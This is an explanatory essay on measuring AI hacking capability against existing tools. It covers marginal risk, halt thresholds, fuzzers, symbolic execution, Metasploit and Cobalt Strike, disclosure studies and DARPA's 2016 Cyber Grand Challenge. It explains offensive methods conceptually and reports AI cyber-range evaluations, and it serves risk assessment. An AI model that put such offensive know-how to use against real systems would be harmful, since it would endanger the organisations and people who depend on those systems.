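# Existing hacking tools as the baseline for judging AI offensive cyber capability

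## What does it mean to judge AI hacking against a baseline?

Offensive cyber capability is the ability to break into computer systems and steal from them, spy through them or damage them. Software has done parts of this work for decades. In 1988 the Morris Worm, a program that a graduate student released, copied itself between internet-connected machines without human direction. Today, criminals and security specialists share many tools that search programs for flaws or carry ready-made attacks.

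Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, joined the stock of hacking tools in the 2020s. They read and write code, and developers now run them as agents, meaning that a model operates other software and works through many steps by itself. AI companies and governments test how well each new model hacks, and the larger companies have published conditions under which they would restrict a model's release or further development.

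The baseline is what attackers can already do without an AI model, and how much money and effort it takes them. A test can show that a model breaks into a practice network, but whether the model makes attackers more dangerous depends on how much it improves on that baseline.

### The stages of an attack

An attack usually starts from a vulnerability, a flaw in software or its configuration that an attacker could use. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines *vulnerability* more broadly to include weak procedures, so a help desk that resets passwords for anyone who phones would count. An exploit is code or a method that uses a vulnerability to gain unauthorised access or control. A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to those who could fix it. Many attackers don't need zero-days, because organisations often leave published flaws unpatched.

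Five stages are enough to describe most intrusions.

| Stage | What the attacker does | What older tools already automate |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a flaw | Searches the target's software and settings for a vulnerability | A great deal: scanners look for known flaws, and fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of altered inputs and record those that make it fail, turn up new ones |
| Writing an exploit | Turns the flaw into access | Exploitation frameworks such as Metasploit supply ready-made exploits for known flaws; a new flaw usually needs a skilled person |
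| Getting in | Uses an exploit, a stolen password or a deceptive email to take over a first machine | Password guessing and mass mailing |
| Moving through the network | Gains higher privileges and reaches the machines that matter | Single moves; a person normally picks the route |
| Causing harm | Steals, encrypts, alters or shuts down | The encrypting and copying; a person normally decides what is worth taking |

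Specialists divide the sequence into more stages. MITRE's *ATT&CK Matrix for Enterprise*, which many security teams use, has fourteen headings, from reconnaissance to impact. Attackers can skip stages, for example by buying a stolen password instead of finding a flaw.

An attack succeeds only if the attacker completes every stage it involves, so the chances of completing each stage multiply. An attacker with a 90% chance of completing each of four stages but only a 5% chance of writing a working exploit would succeed about 3% of the time. Perfecting the four easy stages would raise that figure to 5%, while a 50% chance of writing a working exploit would raise it to 33%. An AI model that excels only at stages attackers already find easy therefore changes little. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, advises companies to look for the bottlenecks in an attack and ask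 whether a model eases them.

### Puzzles, ranges and red teams

Testers can't let a model attack real companies, so they use substitutes. The simplest is the capture-the-flag task, or CTF, a hacking puzzle that the player solves by retrieving a hidden string. CTFs are cheap to run and easy to score, but the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) noted in its April 2026 *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that even the hardest ones test skills only in isolation.

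A cyber range is a simulated network in which a tester can try a whole multi-step attack. According to NIST's leaflet *Cyber Ranges*, it may combine real hardware with virtual machines and imitate ordinary internet traffic. One of AISI's ranges copies a corporate network and takes 32 steps to complete, which AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. It has no defenders, and there is no penalty for setting off an alarm. A hardened target, meaning a system with current patches and strong security controls, is harder to attack.

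The baseline closest to a real attack is a red team, a group of human specialists whom an organisation hires to attack it as a real adversary would. In its entry for *red team exercise*, NIST stresses that the exercise should reflect real-world conditions.

AISI also measures models against human speed. It timed experts on over a third of the tasks in its narrower test suite and relied on estimates for the rest. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, had an 80% chance of success on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. This is a baseline of a sort and is useful for following progress, but it compares a model with a person. To learn what the model adds to an attacker, a tester has to compare an attacker who has the model with the same attacker without it.

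### Marginal risk

The name for that difference is marginal risk. For a given attacker and a given target:

*marginal risk = chance of success with existing tools and the model − chance of success with existing tools alone*

Existing tools appear in both terms, because an attacker who gains a model does not give up the fuzzer.

Cost has a matching version. If an attacker can try again and again, the expected cost of one success is the cost of an attempt divided by its chance of success. The marginal saving is then:

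*marginal saving = cost per success with existing tools alone − cost per success with existing tools and the model*

In a hypothetical example, a novice and an expert with the same AI model each try to hack a mid-sized company that has several unpatched machines. An attempt takes either of them 40 hours without the model and 20 hours with it.

| | Chance, tools alone | Chance, tools and model | Marginal risk | Hours per success, tools alone | Hours per success, tools and model |
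|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 2% | 20% | 18 points | 2,000 | 100 |
| Expert | 80% | 84% | 4 points | 50 | about 24 |

The model greatly raises a novice's chance of breaking in on each attempt but raises an expert's very little, because the expert would have succeeded without it. It cuts the hours per success by a factor of twenty for the novice and by about half for the expert.

If each of them spends a 2,000-hour working year attacking companies of this kind, the novice goes from one break-in to 20 and the expert from 40 to 84, which is the larger increase. Whether society should worry more about novices or experts then depends on how many there are of each. A hundred novices would add 1,900 break-ins a year, while one expert would add 44.

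Marginal risk also depends on the target. Against a hardened bank, the novice might fail every time with or without the model, while the expert's chance of success might rise from 1% to 6%. A figure for a model's marginal risk is therefore meaningful only if it specifies the attacker and the target.

Researchers have started to measure AI hacking against a baseline. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* found a larger speed-up for novices than for technically trained people, though the difference between working with and without AI was not statistically significant. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) models nine attack scenarios and separates uplift (the measured gain from having the model) by how well attacks work, how many there are, and which targets attackers can reach. The researchers consider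 their numbers useful for ranking risks but don't treat them as forecasts.

### Why the choice of bar matters for a halt

A halt trigger is a stated condition that requires developers to stop or pause training more capable models once a model meets it. Its effect depends on its wording, and the two most natural wordings both fail.

Suppose the trigger for a halt is that a model "can automate vulnerability discovery". Fuzzers met that condition, read literally, long before anyone had trained a large language model, so a developer could fairly object that meeting it is not evidence about AI. "Can carry out an attack without human help" has a similar defect, since the Morris Worm did so in 1988, though only with a few fixed techniques. Everyone involved would presumably understand the words to mean something better than those older programs, but they would end up arguing about how much better,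 and at what, when a halt was at stake.

The opposite wording is that a model "adds something" to what attackers can do. A chatbot that explains an error message saves a novice ten minutes, but so does a good search engine. Every model may meet this bar, so it is useless for telling models apart.

A workable threshold has to state who the attacker is, what the target is, which tools belong to the baseline and how large a gain counts. The baseline also needs a date, because if it includes last year's AI models, this year's model has less to add. Companies have so far left the size of the gain vague. The Frontier Model Forum observes that their thresholds refer to "significant", "meaningful" or "material" uplift, and that developers must use their own judgement about what those words mean.

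The baseline matters because a halt to AI training can only prevent the harm that further training would add. If criminals with ordinary tools already break into a badly run hospital four times out of five, that is a serious danger, but pausing training would not reduce it. An absolute bar, such as completing a particular cyber range, is easier to check because it only requires testing the model. A marginal bar also requires measuring the same attackers without the model, and the US National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that no widely accepted framework exists even for evaluating the capabilities themselves. An absolute bar may therefore be the practical choice, but the only good reason to set it at one height over another is an estimate of marginal risk.

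### How the idea entered the debate on AI

Marginal risk became a standard term in AI policy through a debate over whether developers should publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone can run and alter a model whose weights are public, and its developer cannot take it back. According to *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a Columbia University meeting, Rishi Bommasani, Sayash Kapoor and others urged people in a policy brief to compare the risk of such open models with that of closed models or existing technology.

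*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out six steps for judging a model's risk against a baseline. The analyst names the threat, describes the existing risk, describes the existing defences, gives evidence of the risk the model adds, considers how easily defenders could adapt, and states the uncertainties. The group checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. Taken alone, those six studies had not shown an increase in risk, though their conclusions could still be right.

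The group also worked through two cases of its own. It found that open models added considerable risk in the case of sexual images altered without the subject's consent. For automated vulnerability detection, it judged the marginal risk low. It counted fuzzers and Metasploit as part of the existing risk. The existing defences it listed were layered security, rewards for people who report flaws, and defenders' ability to run the same detection tools first. It knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded in automating vulnerability detection with open models.

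That verdict dates from February 2024, when the best models could barely finish beginner-level hacking tasks, and it should not be applied to the models of 2026. It also rested on Kapoor and colleagues' stated assumption that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that better models would not upset the balance between attack and defence. The procedure has held up better. Its fifth step in particular fills a gap in the simple formula, because the chance of success with the model depends on whether the defenders have the model too.

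### Applying it stage by stage

Potter, Guo and colleagues (2025), a group led from the University of California, Berkeley, made the most thorough attempt to apply the idea to a whole attack. Their paper, *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, defines marginal risk as new threats that AI introduces, or old ones that it amplifies, beyond traditional methods of attack. They divided cyberattacks into seven steps, collected 34 sets of test tasks, and narrowed more than 500 publications from 2021 to August 2025 to 183. They rated AI's effect on each step on a four-tier scale: no demonstrated effect, demonstrated in research papers, demonstrated in real attacks, and deployed at large scale.

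In the early stages of an attack, state-linked hackers had used language models to gather information about their victims. Simple AI agents could find machines on a network, but could not work out which service on a particular target was vulnerable. The evidence on exploits came mostly from the laboratory, and real-world reports were largely of cruder attacks, such as flooding a website with traffic. Attackers had also used AI to guess passwords and get around two-factor authentication.

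There was less evidence for the later steps. AI could write simple exploits but could not chain several together. Staying hidden inside a network for long was still confined to research papers, and none of the 34 sets of tasks tested this skill. The largest effects were outside the seven steps, in attacks on people. For example, fraudsters in Hong Kong used a faked video call with a chief financial officer to steal $25 million.

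Part of this is now out of date. In spring 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed the 32-step corporate range in 3 of 10 attempts, and that a later version had done so in 6 of 10. To do this, the model had to chain the steps together, though the network was undefended and AISI had provided the first foothold.

The four-tier scale has a more basic limit that newer models do not fix. It measures how far the use of AI has spread, not how much AI helps attackers. An AI-assisted traffic flood counts as third tier, but the AI may add nothing to the attacker's chance of success, because criminals could rent such floods long before chatbots. Potter and colleagues also asked experts how the balance between attackers and defenders would shift. The 34 who completed the survey expected attackers to hold an advantage of 31.7% within two years, shrinking to 0.46% within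 ten, but these are opinions from a small sample that the researchers recruited through colleagues.

Only a few of the studies in the review compare AI with earlier methods. Those that compared it with conventional tools for analysing source code had mixed results. Studies from 2023 and mid-2024 found AI-generated phishing less effective than phishing written by humans, and later ones found it as effective as an expert's. These comparisons treat AI as a replacement for the older method, but a real attacker would have both. If a model and a fuzzer each find ten flaws in a program, with no overlap, they tie in a comparison, but an attacker who runs both has twenty flaws to choose from.

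## What do fuzzers and exploitation frameworks already automate?

The number of flaws a fuzzer leaves for an AI model to find depends on how the fuzzer searches, how much work people have put into connecting it to the target, and whether someone else has already fuzzed the same software.

### How a fuzzer searches

Most modern fuzzers are coverage-guided, meaning that they track which parts of a program each input reaches. Ding and Le Goues (2021), in *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs*, set out the method as a loop:

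1. Start with a pool of sample inputs, such as a few valid pictures for an image viewer.
2. Pick one and alter it slightly, for instance by flipping a bit.
3. Run the program on the altered input and record which code ran.
4. If the program fails, report the failure and the input that caused it.
5. If the program did not fail but the input reached code that no earlier input had reached, add that input to the pool.
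6. Repeat from step 2 until the time runs out.

Step 5 makes the search efficient. Suppose a program crashes only on files that begin with four particular bytes, and it checks them one at a time. A byte has 256 possible values, so random guessing would take about 4.3 billion attempts on average. A coverage-guided fuzzer can keep each partial success, because a correct first byte makes the program run its second check, which is new code. If the fuzzer always works from its best input so far and changes one of the four bytes at random, each correct byte takes about 1,024 attempts, and all four take about 4,100.

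Testers usually also compile extra checks, called sanitizers, into the program. Many memory errors have no visible effect when they happen, and a sanitizer turns them into failures the fuzzer can record.

Google has run fuzzers on open-source software since 2016 through its free service OSS-Fuzz. After five months, the service covered 47 projects and had found over 1,000 bugs (Chang, Arya and colleagues, 2017, *OSS-Fuzz*). *Does Programming Language Matter?* (Shirai, Nourry and colleagues, 2026) reports that OSS-Fuzz covered 1,311 projects by September 2025 and has helped find and fix over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs.

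The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers and Android phones, has its own fuzzer, syzkaller. Its inputs are sequences of system calls, the requests that ordinary programs make to the kernel. Google's syzbot service runs syzkaller continuously and has reported more than 13,500 bugs to developers' mailing lists since 2017, according to *Syzbot BoF* (Nogikh, Potapenko and colleagues, 2025). *Syzbot 7 years of continuous kernel fuzzing*, a 2023 talk at the Linux Plumbers Conference, put the service's hardware at 150 to 200 virtual machines, which is modest for that many bugs.

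Anyone can download syzkaller and the fuzzers that OSS-Fuzz uses, so they belong in the baseline for any attacker with the skill to set them up.

### What people still supply

A fuzzer generates bytes, but someone has to write a harness, also called a fuzz target, to connect those bytes to the code under test. A harness is a short function that takes arbitrary bytes, converts them into the input the program needs, and runs the program on it. Code that no harness reaches goes untested, however long the fuzzer runs. OSS-Fuzz relies on each project's developers to write their own harnesses.

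GStreamer plays media files on many Linux desktops. It had been in Google's OSS-Fuzz service for seven years when Antonio Morales of GitHub's security team examined it in December 2024 and found 29 new vulnerabilities. It had two active harnesses, which together reached about 19% of its code, while the encryption library OpenSSL had 139. Morales's GitHub article, *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing*, also describes a Linux document viewer that relied on a little-used library called DjVuLibre. OSS-Fuzz tested the viewer's PDF component but not DjVuLibre, and a flaw in DjVuLibre allowed a malicious file to take over the computer of anyone who opened it.

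Kernel fuzzing has a similar bottleneck. Syzkaller needs a description of each system call it tests, and its effectiveness depends on descriptions that people write by hand, according to *SoK* (Bai, She and colleagues, 2026), a review of how developers find and fix kernel bugs.

Programmers had partly automated writing fuzzing harnesses before language models were used for it. *A Case Study on Automated Fuzz Target Generation for Large Codebases* (2019) reports that automatically generated harnesses found about twenty times as many bugs as a single hand-written one. Most of the bugs were shallow, meaning that a wide range of inputs triggered them almost immediately, and at least a few were duplicates. Even so, for some years an attacker looking for easy flaws in a neglected program has not needed an expert to write each harness.

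People also have to sort the results. Ding and Le Goues classified 23,907 bugs that OSS-Fuzz had reported by 2020.

| What the bug mainly does | Share of bugs |
|---|---|
| Crashes the program or exhausts its resources | 52% |
| Shows that the program's logic went wrong, with uncertain consequences | 23% |
| Lets the program read memory it should not read | 14% |
| Lets the program write past the end of a block of memory | 2% |

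The last class matters most to an attacker who wants control, because it can let them run their own code. More than four years of fuzzing across 316 projects found 438 bugs of this class. Across all classes, 13% of bugs were flaky, meaning that the same input did not reliably reproduce them.

However, the label on a crash is a poor guide to how dangerous the bug is. Of the 6,946 fixed kernel bugs that Bai and colleagues examined, 26.5% had symptoms that looked harmless, such as a warning or a hang. In about a tenth of those, the developers' fix changed code that protects memory, which suggests that about 200 harmless-looking reports came from serious bugs. Tools can now remove duplicate reports and estimate severity, but finding the underlying cause of a kernel crash still takes an expert.

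Many serious flaws never cause a crash. Suppose an online shop shows a customer someone else's order when she changes the order number in the web address. The program has done what its code instructs, so a fuzzer that detects only failures records nothing. A developer can make the fuzzer detect more flaws by adding a test of correct behaviour to the harness, for example that two methods of calculating a result must agree. OSS-Fuzz caught an arithmetic error in OpenSSL, which Chang and colleagues cite as proof that fuzzing can find logic bugs. But someone has to know the correct behaviour, which for the online shop means knowing which customer owns which order.

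Morales also describes flaws that a fuzzer misses even though its inputs reach the faulty code. In one example, a function ran 1,910 times without failing because it divided by zero only when one field had one exact value. Fuzzers get their speed from small inputs and time limits of a few milliseconds, so they also miss flaws that need large inputs or long runs. One flaw in a widely used library appears only with more than two gigabytes of input, and another took 12 hours to trigger.

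### Why extra machines add so few bugs

A wealthy attacker could try to make up for these weaknesses with more computing power. In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) studied how much this would help, using more than four processor-years of fuzzing on almost three hundred open-source programs. They simulated multiple machines by rescaling the running time of long runs on single machines, so eight hours on one machine counted as one hour on eight machines that share every discovery instantly. This favors the attacker, since real machines lose some time in sharing.

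Across most of the programs, each doubling of the machines added roughly the same number of new bugs. If *m* is the factor by which the number of machines grows, then

*additional bugs found in the same time ≈ c × log₂(m)*

where *c* is the number of new bugs per doubling and depends on the program. On 25 programs with known vulnerabilities, this relation explained more than 97% of the variation in the average number found.

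In a hypothetical case from Böhme and Falk, Google has stopped finding bugs with 25,000 machines, so it fuzzes for a month on 2.5 million and finds five new critical bugs. A hundredfold increase is 6.6 doublings, so five bugs put *c* at about 0.75. Google then fixes them, and an attacker runs the same fuzzer for a month on even more machines.

| Attacker's machines | Multiple of Google's 2.5 million | Expected new critical bugs |
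|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2 | 0.75 |
| 25 million | 10 | 2.5 |
| 250 million | 100 | 5 |
| 2.5 billion | 1,000 | 7.5 |

Going from 2.5 million machines to 25 million costs 9 million extra machines per bug. Going from 25 million to 250 million costs 90 million per bug. (Böhme and Falk give the attacker with 5 million machines a chance of about 15% or less of finding anything. That looks too low on their own relation, since an expectation of 0.75 bugs implies a chance of around one half.)

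Bugs differ enormously in how rarely a random input triggers them. If a random input has probability *p* of triggering a bug, the chance of having found it after *n* inputs is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Take three bugs that occur once in a million inputs, once in ten million and once in a hundred million. After a million inputs, the chances of having found them are 63%, 10% and 1%. After ten million, they are almost 100%, 63% and 10%. Each tenfold increase in inputs therefore puts about one more bug within reach, as long as rarer bugs remain. Böhme and Falk note that this relation would fail if all the bugs were equally hard to trigger.

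Finding the same bugs faster takes comparatively little extra compute. In one study, 512 machines took less than a minute to reproduce the crashes that one machine had taken nearly six hours to find.

*UltraFuzz* (2020) is the one direct challenge to the law. It reported that carefully coordinated parallel fuzzers achieved greater speed-ups than the number of machines would predict, and suggested that this might undermine the law. But if doubling the machines is worth somewhat more than doubling the inputs, *c* goes up and the curve keeps its shape.

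A better search method is a more serious challenge. Practitioners whom Böhme and Falk consulted pointed out that a fuzzer that knows the format of its input can find a bug in orders of magnitude fewer tries, because an input that is one in a trillion for a blind search may be one in a thousand for an informed one. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) models the same point mathematically. In its model, the simplest fuzzers stop finding vulnerabilities after a few months, while more creative testers, even slower ones, are still finding them ten years later. The rates are assumed, so the model illustrates the argument without adding evidence.

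The curve also starts over with every program. When a project joins OSS-Fuzz, the first fuzzing session finds a bug in about 36% of cases and the second in 20%, according to *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025), a study of a million sessions. In the median project that Shirai and colleagues studied, the service finds about one bug for every fifty builds. *Fuzzing at Scale* (2024) argues that shallow fuzzing of many programs finds bugs faster than deep fuzzing of a few. An attacker with ordinary tools therefore has a poor chance of finding a bug in a browser that its maker has fuzzed for years, and a much better chance in an obscure program that nobody has tested.

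### Solving for an input instead of guessing

Symbolic execution, which James King introduced in the 1970s, calculates inputs instead of guessing them. Suppose a program reads a number *x* and crashes if 3*x* + 7 equals 1,000,000. A fuzzer that tries random 32-bit numbers has a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of causing the crash on each attempt. A symbolic execution engine treats *x* as an unknown and collects the conditions it must meet for the program to reach the crash. It then passes them to a constraint solver, a program that finds values meeting such conditions, and the solver returns 333,331.

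Symbolic execution is limited by the number of routes through a program. Every yes-or-no decision that depends on the input can split a route in two, so thirty independent decisions can produce about a billion routes. A loop whose length depends on the input can produce an unlimited number. *A Survey of Symbolic Execution Techniques* (2016) describes this path explosion as one of the method's main challenges. *Symbolic Execution in Practice* (2025) still lists it as a core difficulty, along with conditions that are too hard to solve and the need to imitate everything outside the program, such as files and network traffic. Engineers therefore often use symbolic execution to get a fuzzer past the checks that block it, as machines did in the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest between automatic hacking systems.

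The same algebra can produce an exploit, which has to make the program do something the attacker chose rather than just crash. In *PhD Thesis*, a post about his later work, the security researcher Sean Heelan recalls building a system that did this for his 2009 master's thesis. It collected the conditions for reaching the crash, added a logical statement describing a successful exploit, and used a solver to find an input that met both.

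In *AEG*, Avgerinos, Cha and colleagues (2011) presented what they called the first end-to-end system for automatic exploit generation, which both finds flaws and writes exploits for them. The system used no language models. They ran it on 14 open-source projects, and it produced 16 exploits that hijacked the program's control flow, meaning they redirected the program to instructions of the attacker's choice. Two of the 16 used zero-days.

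The targets were small, however. According to Heelan, his approach works on systems with few protections, such as cheap internet-connected devices, but nobody had a good way to scale the underlying technique to something like a web browser. Modern operating systems also shuffle the memory layout and refuse to run code from areas meant for data. An exploit for a hardened target may have to get around several such defences, which can rarely be expressed in a single formula. For most of the following decade, writing such exploits remained the work of specialists.

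### What Metasploit and Cobalt Strike package

Users of exploitation frameworks don't need that skill because the frameworks distribute exploits that other people wrote. The security researcher HD Moore released Metasploit in 2003. The security company Rapid7 bought it in 2009, and the core version is still free. It contains more than 2,000 exploit modules, each written for a known vulnerability in particular versions of a program.

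Metasploit separates the exploit from the payload, which is the code that runs once the exploit has worked. Many earlier exploits were single-purpose scripts, and users had to rewrite part of the script to get a different result. In Metasploit, the user picks an exploit module and a compatible payload, then fills in details such as the target's address. Other modules scan networks, guess passwords, or gather information from a machine after the break-in. Users can run all of these modules without being able to write them.

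Cobalt Strike, a commercial product that Raphael Mudge launched in 2012, is mainly used after the first break-in. Red teams buy it to imitate a capable intruder. The operator plants its main component, a program called Beacon, on a compromised machine. Beacon contacts the operator's server at intervals for instructions and can disguise this traffic as ordinary web browsing. Several operators can share the same compromised machines and use one machine to reach the next.

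Neither Metasploit nor Cobalt Strike selects a victim, and neither ordinarily discovers new flaws. A Metasploit user has to find out what software the target runs and whether its owner has patched it, and a badly chosen exploit may crash the service and alert the defenders. A Cobalt Strike user needs a way to plant its Beacon payload, often a deceptive email, and then decides which account to take over, how long to stay quiet, which files to steal and when to stop.

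These decisions are hard to automate by brute search. Heelan explains why in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* (2026), a post prompted by his success in getting language models to write exploits. An exploit writer can fail a thousand times on a private copy of the software, and a simple test shows when an attempt has worked. An intruder inside a real network has to do some of the searching there, where one wrong move can get them detected and thrown out. Fuzzers, solvers and exploit libraries help with the work that tolerates failure, while exploitation frameworks shorten the work inside the network but still need a person to carry it out.

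### What happened when such tools became public

Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema provoked the best-known early dispute in April 1995, when they released SATAN, the Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks. SATAN scanned the machines on a network for known weaknesses and explained each one in a web browser. Farmer and Venema wanted to show administrators what intruders could already see. Newspapers compared the release to handing out weapons, and Farmer parted with his employer, Silicon Graphics, over it.

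The predicted wave of break-ins after SATAN's release did not come. Other scanners were already circulating, and defenders quickly wrote programs that detected SATAN scans. Nobody carefully measured break-ins before and after the release, so the episode is weak evidence either that publication was harmless or that it helped. In late 1996 Farmer scanned some 1,700 prominent sites, including bank and newspaper sites, and judged well over half of them open to break-in or disruption by known methods. Their administrators could have found the same weaknesses with his free tool at any time in the previous year and a half.

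A later study, *Before We Knew It* (Bilge and Dumitraș, 2012), used records of actual attacks from 11 million computers to trace 18 vulnerabilities that attackers had exploited before disclosure. After disclosure, the volume of attacks on them rose by as much as 100,000 times. Attackers learn from disclosure that a flaw exists, and exploit code often follows soon afterwards, so the rise cannot be credited to the code alone.

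*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) came closer to isolating the effect of publicity by comparing vulnerabilities that researchers had disclosed in full to everyone with those disclosed through restricted channels. Full disclosure brought attacks sooner and spread them across more of the potential targets, but did not change the total volume of attacks. On this evidence, publication mostly reduces the time defenders have to patch. An organisation that patches within days may lose little, while one that patches after three months is exposed for longer.

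*Exploit Prediction Scoring System* (Jay Jacobs, Sasha Romanosky and colleagues, 2021) presents a model that defenders use to decide which vulnerabilities to patch first. The model was fitted to about 25,000 vulnerabilities, of which 3.7% had recorded attacks within a year of publication. In the model, published exploit code multiplies the odds of an attack by about 4.5, and a ready-made module in Metasploit or a similar framework by about 7.4. A 2% chance of attack would rise to about 8% with published code, or to about 13% with a module.

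These multipliers overstate the modules' own effect on attacks, by an amount nobody has established. People tend to write modules for easily exploited flaws in popular software, which criminals would favour anyway. Security companies also write detection rules for well-known exploits, so attacks that use them are more likely to be recorded. *Comparing Vulnerability Severity and Exploits Using Case-Control Studies* (Luca Allodi and Fabio Massacci, 2014) dealt with part of this problem by matching attacked vulnerabilities with similar ones that had not been attacked. Public exploit code still predicted attack much better than the official severity score did. An exploit for sale on criminal markets was a better predictor still, so free public code is evidently only part of what attackers use.

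Cobalt Strike is the clearest case of criminals taking over a defenders' tool. Its makers vet their customers, but criminals spread cracked copies and older leaked versions. The security company Proofpoint saw attackers use it 161% more in 2020 than in 2019. In 2023 Microsoft linked the ransomware families that used cracked copies to more than 68 attacks on healthcare organisations in more than 19 countries. That year, Microsoft and Fortra, the product's current owner, obtained a US court order to disrupt the servers behind such attacks.

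Police followed in June 2024 with Operation Morpheus, which Britain's National Crime Agency led and Europol coordinated. Over one week, investigators gave internet providers in 27 countries a list of 690 addresses that hosted illegal copies of Cobalt Strike, and the providers took 593 offline. Fortra reported in March 2025 that the number of unauthorised copies it observed had fallen by 80% in two years. This enforcement was possible because Cobalt Strike has an owner, a licence and recognisable servers. But it reduced the use of only one product, and some attackers had already moved to free alternatives such as Sliver, so the fall in cracked copies does not show an equal fall in intrusions.

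The same tool helps defenders and attackers differently because they have different work to do after running it. A developer who fuzzes a program and fixes the bugs found leaves fewer for anyone who later runs the same fuzzer, so Böhme and Falk's curve favours defenders here. OSS-Fuzz keeps each report private until developers fix the bug or 90 days pass, and the median fix took about five days in Ding and Le Goues's data. Exploitation frameworks leave defenders more work. A red team can use Metasploit to show a hospital that its machines are vulnerable, but the hospital must then patch all of them, while an intruder needs only one that it missed.

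Public fuzzing can work against defenders if bugs are fixed slowly. Syzbot sends its crash reports to open mailing lists, which attackers can read as easily as developers. Bai and colleagues found that most of the bugs they could analyse took a median of 33 days to fix, and those whose cause lay in a different part of the kernel from the crash took a median of 55 days. Many devices get the fix even later, once their manufacturers pass it on.

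## What did the machines in the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge achieve?

Fuzzers, constraint solvers and exploitation frameworks each automate part of an attack, and a person connects the parts. In 2014 the US military's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) offered prizes for machines that could find, prove and patch software flaws without human help, which it called cyber reasoning systems. The contest, the Cyber Grand Challenge, had a budget of $55 million, according to Communications of the ACM, and more than 100 teams registered. Seven qualified for the final, held on 4 August 2016 in Las Vegas alongside the hacker convention DEF CON.

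Each machine ran on 64 servers that DARPA supplied. The machines had no outside network connection, so the teams could only watch while a robot carried data out on discs. The event's schedule covered eleven hours, but the game itself took about nine and a quarter, divided into 96 rounds, according to the log in Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge*.

### How the machines scored points

Over the day the machines received 82 targets, usually 15 at a time. Each target was a small network service that the organisers had written for the contest with at least one vulnerability. The machines got the compiled program but not its source code, and each of the seven machines ran its own copy. A machine could submit exploits to use against its rivals' copies, or a patched replacement for its own.

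According to *House Rules*, the organisers' account of the scoring (Price, Zhivich and colleagues, 2018), an exploit counted only if it gave one of two kinds of proof. It could crash the target with agreed values in two of the processor's registers, one of which determines the instruction that runs next, which stood for taking control of a machine. Or it could leak four bytes from a secret area of memory, which stood for stealing data.

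For each target in each round, a machine earned

*points = 100 × availability × security × attack*

The availability score ranged from 0 to 1 and fell if a patch broke the service or slowed it by more than about 5%. The security score was 2 if no rival had exploited the machine's copy of the service and 1 if any had. The attack score was 1 plus the fraction of the six rivals that the machine had exploited.

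| One machine, one target, one round | Points |
|---|---|
| Does nothing, and no rival exploits its copy | 200 |
| Does nothing, and a rival exploits its copy | 100 |
| Takes its service down to install a patch | 0 |
| Keeps its copy safe and exploits three of six rivals | 300 |
| Keeps its copy safe and exploits all six | 400 |

A machine lost a full round of points when it installed a patch. If a rival was already exploiting the service, the machine lost 100 points by patching but gained 100 in every later round, so it soon had a net gain. If no rival ever found the flaw, it lost 200 points and gained nothing. Rivals could also download every patch and look for mistakes in it.

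### How Mayhem worked

The winner was Mayhem, which the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure had developed from research at Carnegie Mellon University. *Unleashing MAYHEM on Binary Code* (Cha, Avgerinos and colleagues) had presented the research version, which already produced working exploits from compiled programs. The company built a full cycle around it for the contest.

A fuzzer and a symbolic execution engine worked together to find flaws in each target. Whenever either produced an input that reached new code, it added the input to a database they shared, according to the company's chief executive, David Brumley, quoted in Defense One (2016). *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* (Brumley 2018) credits the fuzzer with 67% of the bugs and the symbolic engine with 33%. This split understates the symbolic engine's contribution, because the engine often solved for an input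 that passed a difficult check, and the fuzzer then found the bug from that input.

A crash alone was not enough, so another component built an exploit by searching for a variation of the crashing input that would give one of the two accepted proofs. Mechanical Phish, the third-placed machine, worked similarly. It included a small constraint solver in every exploit to calculate the input that would produce the required values.

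Mayhem made two kinds of patch. One added general protections to the whole program, whether or not Mayhem had found a flaw in it. The other added a safety check where a particular bug occurred. Mayhem then replayed test inputs it had generated from the original program to see whether the patched version still behaved correctly and how much slower it was.

Mayhem lost points for patching, so it held most patches back until there were signs that an attack was likely. One sign was finding a bug within seconds, because the other machines would then probably find it too, as team captain Alex Rebert explains in *Inside DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge*, a ForAllSecure podcast. Mayhem also sent rivals inputs that only crashed their services, to get them to waste a round on a patch. It patched only 10 of the 82 targets.

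Most of these components already existed, and the new achievement was getting the whole chain to run unattended. According to *Cyber Grand Shellphish* (Team Shellphish, 2017), written by the makers of Mechanical Phish, all seven machines relied on the free fuzzer AFL.

### The results

| Machine | Team | Points | Targets it exploited | Targets on which rivals exploited it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayhem | ForAllSecure | 270,042 | 11 | 16 |
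| Xandra | TECHx | 262,036 | 4 | 14 |
| Mechanical Phish | Shellphish | 254,452 | 15 | 12 |
| Rubeus | Deep Red | 251,759 | 6 | 15 |
| Galactica | CodeJitsu | 247,534 | 9 | 16 |
| Jima | CSDS | 246,437 | 2 | 18 |
| Crspy | disekt | 236,248 | 6 | 17 |

The prizes were $2 million, $1 million and $750,000. One machine proved a flaw modelled on "crackaddr", a bug in the mail program Sendmail that researchers had long used as an example of what automatic tools could not find. DARPA's programme manager, Mike Walker, considered that a huge step.

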